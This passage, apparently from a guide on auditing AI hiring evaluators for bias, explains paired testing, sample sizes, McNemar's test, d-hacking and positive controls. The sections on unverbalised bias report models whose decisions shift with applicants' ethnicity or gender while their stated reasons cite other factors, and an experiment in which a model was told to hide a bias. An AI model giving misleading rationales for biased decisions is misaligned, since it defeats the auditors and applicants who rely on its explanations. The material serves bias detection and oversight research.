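Showing each pair in both orders cancels this out. Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and the models slightly preferred A. When he gave each label to men and women equally often, the gender gap disappeared, which suggests that the procedure wasn't causing the gap. The hospital can run a similar check with two differently worded versions that express no opinion. Their score should be close to zero.

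The tester should set the limit in advance because a fair-looking result is easy to find afterwards. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, for choosing tests, deliberately or not, that make a system look fair when it isn't. A vendor is d-hacking if it tries ten prompts and reports only the one with the best result.

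Retesting matters when the model changes, because the bias can reverse. In an audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and GPT-4o-mini favoured Black ones. An employer that tested the first model and later switched to the second would have been wrong about which group its evaluator favoured.

### How many pairs are enough

Suppose an evaluator prefers the version with praise in 60% of 566 pairs and the critical version in 40%, with no ties. The signed preference score is 20. If *w* and *l* are the shares of wins and losses and *n* is the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

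100 × 1.96 × √((*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²) / *n*).

Here that gives

100 × 1.96 × √(0.96 / 566) ≈ 8,

so the interval runs from about 12 to 28. The evaluator clearly favours praise, although the size of the preference is uncertain.

Smaller preferences are harder to measure. If the score were 6, the interval would run from about −2 to 14. A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant bias", but the result would also be consistent with a score of 14. When there are no ties and the score is near zero, a given margin requires about (196 / margin)² pairs.

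| Margin of error, in points | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 384 |
| 5 | 1,537 |
| 2 | 9,604 |
| 1 | 38,416 |

Even with 9,600 pairs, the tester would miss a true score of 2 about half the time, because the interval would include zero. The tester would need about 19,600 pairs to detect it four times out of five.

Whether such a small preference is worth detecting depends on how many people the evaluator judges. A score of 2 means that the critical version loses 51 close contests in 100 instead of 50. A hospital that fills 20 posts a year would probably never notice the difference. Over 100,000 close contests at hundreds of employers, sceptics would lose about 1,000 that they would have won with a fair evaluator. It makes sense for the vendor to run the large test and for the hospital to run a smaller one with its own job advert.

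The limit also determines how many pairs the tester needs. Suppose the hospital accepts scores between −5 and 5, and an evaluator passes only if its whole interval is inside that range. With 566 pairs the interval is about 16 points wide, so no evaluator can pass. With 9,600 pairs, an evaluator passes if its score is between −3 and 3. This rule stops a vendor from passing by running a test too small to find anything. Yashwant and colleagues use three verdicts, "pass", "investigate" and "fail". The hospital could investigate whenever the interval crosses the limit, and fail an evaluator when the whole interval is outside it.

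People can't carefully check 9,600 pairs, but they can check 40 pairs of opinion sentences. The tester can insert each pair into 240 applications to make 9,600 combinations, although these contain less information than 9,600 separate pairs. If one critical sentence happens to sound rude, it will lose in all 240 applications, and the margin of error has to allow for this repetition. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem because they used each job advert for four pairs, so they calculated their margins by resampling whole adverts instead of single pairs.

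Many evaluators accept or reject each applicant separately, and then only the pairs with different decisions show a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, compares these two numbers:

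(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The gap in acceptance rates was still only 2.12 points, because the model made the same decision for both applicants in 94% of pairs.

### Four further checks

A score near zero could mean that the evaluator ignores views about AI, or that the test couldn't have detected a bias. For example, the software might cut off cover letters before the sentence about AI. A positive control guards against the second possibility by including a difference the test should detect. *Minimal But Conditional* used one to confirm that its models noticed real differences in candidates' quality, and noted that bias studies rarely check whether their method can detect bias at all.

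The hospital could remove B's payroll qualification and see whether the score falls. A fall would show that the evaluator reads the application, but not that the test can detect a bias based on opinions. To check that, the hospital could tell a copy of the evaluator to deduct 2 points out of 100 from anyone who criticises AI, then run the same test. The planted bias should be small, because a test that can detect the rejection of every sceptic may still miss a 2-point deduction.

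Having different candidates compete shows whether a preference changes who gets the job. This greatly reduced the scores in Mao and colleagues' experiments. The margin of error depends on the number of ties. With 566 pairs, the margin for a score near zero is about 8 points if there are no ties, but about 2.6 if 90% of the pairs are ties. A score of 5 would be inconclusive with no ties but clear evidence of a preference with 90% ties, so a report that leaves out the number of ties is hard to interpret.

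The hospital could also put B into a pool of 300 invented applicants, once with the doubts and once without, and check whether B gets an interview each time. It should check B's rank as well as B's score. In an illustration with 100 candidates and five jobs, Yashwant and colleagues found that score changes and shortlists stayed within their limits for every group, but a measure of changes in rank gave borderline results. One of these involved the neutral applications, which shows that rankings can be unstable even without bias.

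An evaluator could pass all these tests by ignoring everything an applicant writes about AI, so the hospital also needs a case where something about AI should count. It could keep B's opinion but delete the sentence about checking figures. If the evaluator is meant to give credit for checking, the score should fall. The politician hiring an adviser could test the approved exception, under which support for a halt to frontier AI should add 10 points. The same statement should add nothing to an application for the payroll job.

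Praise and criticism should each be tested against silence, because comparing them only with each other can hide a penalty for having any opinion. Suppose praise and criticism win equally often against each other, but each scores −40 against silence. A test of praise against criticism would give a score of zero and miss the penalty. The two opinions should also be equally strong. "I love these tools" and "I have some reservations" differ in strength as well as direction.

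### Why a model's reasons are not enough

It would be much easier to ask the evaluator to explain its decisions and search the explanations for mentions of B's opinion, but this could miss the opinion's influence. Karvonen and Marks tried this method for race and gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, changing only the clues to race or gender changed the decision. The researchers found no mention of either as a factor in the model's reasoning about any of the 63.

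Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning is more likely to reflect how it got its answer when the problem is hard, because it may need to work through the problem in writing to solve it. Screening a résumé is easier, and a model can give a plausible explanation for almost any decision afterwards.

One invented loan application came from a janitor in Ohio with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it, citing an implausible income for a janitor and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, citing the same figure as a strong income. Either explanation looks reasonable by itself. Similarly, an evaluator could call B's checks "slow" after reading a criticism of AI and "thorough" after reading praise.

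The example is from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, in which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) call such influences unverbalised biases. A single pair proves little, since a model's decision can change for trivial reasons, so they tested the same difference on 1,490 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often. It gave ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of the responses where the decision changed.

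### An automated search for unverbalised bias

A tester who writes pairs about AI will only find biases about AI. Arcuschin and colleagues built a system that proposes possible biases itself and tests for them. They tried it on seven models, using hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

The system first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and lists attributes that might sway a biased person, such as gender or writing style. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions, so it can't tailor its list to them. It also writes instructions for making each attribute more or less prominent.

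Another model uses the instructions to write pairs of applications, and a judge model checks whether each pair differs in anything other than the intended attribute. This check removed 42% of the proposed attributes, which suggests that it is hard to change only one thing. The judge's ratings were within one point of human reviewers' ratings 80% of the time.

Next, the system drops attributes that the model under test openly uses. It checks the model's reasoning about the original applications and removes any attribute the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of them. Later it applies the same threshold to pairs where the decision changed. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as using it, but dismissing the fact as "not a factor" does.

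The system tests the remaining attributes in several rounds. The first uses 20 applications from each group, and each later round doubles the number. After every round, the system applies McNemar's test, keeps an attribute if the evidence is already strong, and drops it if further testing is very unlikely to find an effect. Stopping early saves about a third of the cost.

Testing many attributes also creates false alarms. With a 5% threshold and 40 attributes that make no difference, about two would seem to matter by chance. The system therefore divides the threshold by the number of attributes, which gives 0.125% in this case.

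Most of the effects the search found were between 2 and 6 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic biases favoured minority groups. The search also found biases that a standard audit would probably have missed. QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4.0 points more often when their résumés showed they spoke Spanish, which the job didn't require. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 points more often when applicants wrote formally. These estimates are uncertain, and about a third of the detected effects had 95% intervals that included zero.

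As a positive control, the researchers also told a model to be biased and either to hide the bias or to state it in its reasoning. The system found 85% of the hidden biases, always with the correct direction, and correctly excluded all the stated ones. It was less consistent with natural biases. In five runs on the same model and loan data, it found a gender bias every time but a bias towards minority applicants only twice.

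None of the biases found concerned views about AI. The system can test only attributes that the first model proposes, and if none of the 30 applications mentions AI, that model may never propose one about it. The hospital can add "criticises AI" to the list by hand. It should also keep attributes that the evaluator openly uses, since an evaluator that writes "the candidate's scepticism is a concern" has broken the payroll clause too. If those attributes are dropped, a model that states its reasons more often could look fairer than it is. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalised biases in admissions, partly because it mentioned applicants' demographics so often that the system dropped 87% of the attributes before testing them.

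### When test results don't carry over

A good test result may not predict how an evaluator behaves in use. Zollo and colleagues showed this with 250 invented résumés for a social worker's job, each under white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. Five small models summarised the résumés, and another model played a hiring manager who read only the summaries.

Each model's summaries were about equally good for every group on a common measure of quality, which counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. Llama-2-7B had the best average, so it would have been easy to choose. But when the simulated manager read its summaries, white candidates got interviews about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap between groups was under 2 points. The summaries also differed in tone, length and mentions of qualities such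 as emotional intelligence, which the wording measure did not capture.

If the hospital uses one program to summarise letters and another to score them, it should therefore test the two together. A summary might keep B's doubts but leave out B's checks, and the second program would then give the application a low score based on only part of it.

Who writes the test can also determine which model looks best. Zollo and colleagues had seven models write 1,000 hostile questions each, then measured how often four chatbots gave toxic answers about women. Llama3-8B did worst overall but seemed the fairest when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B seemed less prejudiced than Gemma-2-2B when a hostile question came first, but more prejudiced when the same question followed an ordinary conversation. The hospital should therefore use pairs from several writers, and a vendor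 of AI interviews should test whole conversations as well as single answers.

These experiments used small, older models, and the ones on toxic answers didn't involve judging applicants. Zollo and colleagues intended the experiments to illustrate what can go wrong, so the results don't show how often tests mislead. But studies of hiring decisions have found similar effects. The models Rozado tested clearly favoured women when they compared two CVs, but the difference was negligible when they scored the same CVs one at a time. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps when they used realistic prompts. In three leading models, these gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons first, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

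*Minimal But Conditional* reports more reassuring results on race and gender. It used weaker candidates, casual prompts and talk of "culture fit" to try to provoke bias, and the effects stayed very small. Nobody appears to have tested for bias over views about AI under such a range of conditions.

A test of stated opinions also does little to detect the use of proxies for those opinions. Gaebler and colleagues point out that an evaluator that deletes names before scoring will pass any test that only swaps names. Yet when they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from their teaching applications, the gaps in selection rates between groups barely changed. If the hospital removes opinions before scoring, it will need separate pairs for applicant D. One version could list four years of payroll work at a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, and the other could list the same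 work at a group of similar size that campaigns for faster development.

The most realistic test is the original one, in which invented people apply for real jobs. Each month, the hospital could add a few pairs of invented applications to its live system and remove them before they take up a recruiter's time or a real applicant's interview slot. This would collect pairs too slowly to replace the larger test, but it would use the current model, prompt and job advert, including any changes the vendor hadn't mentioned.
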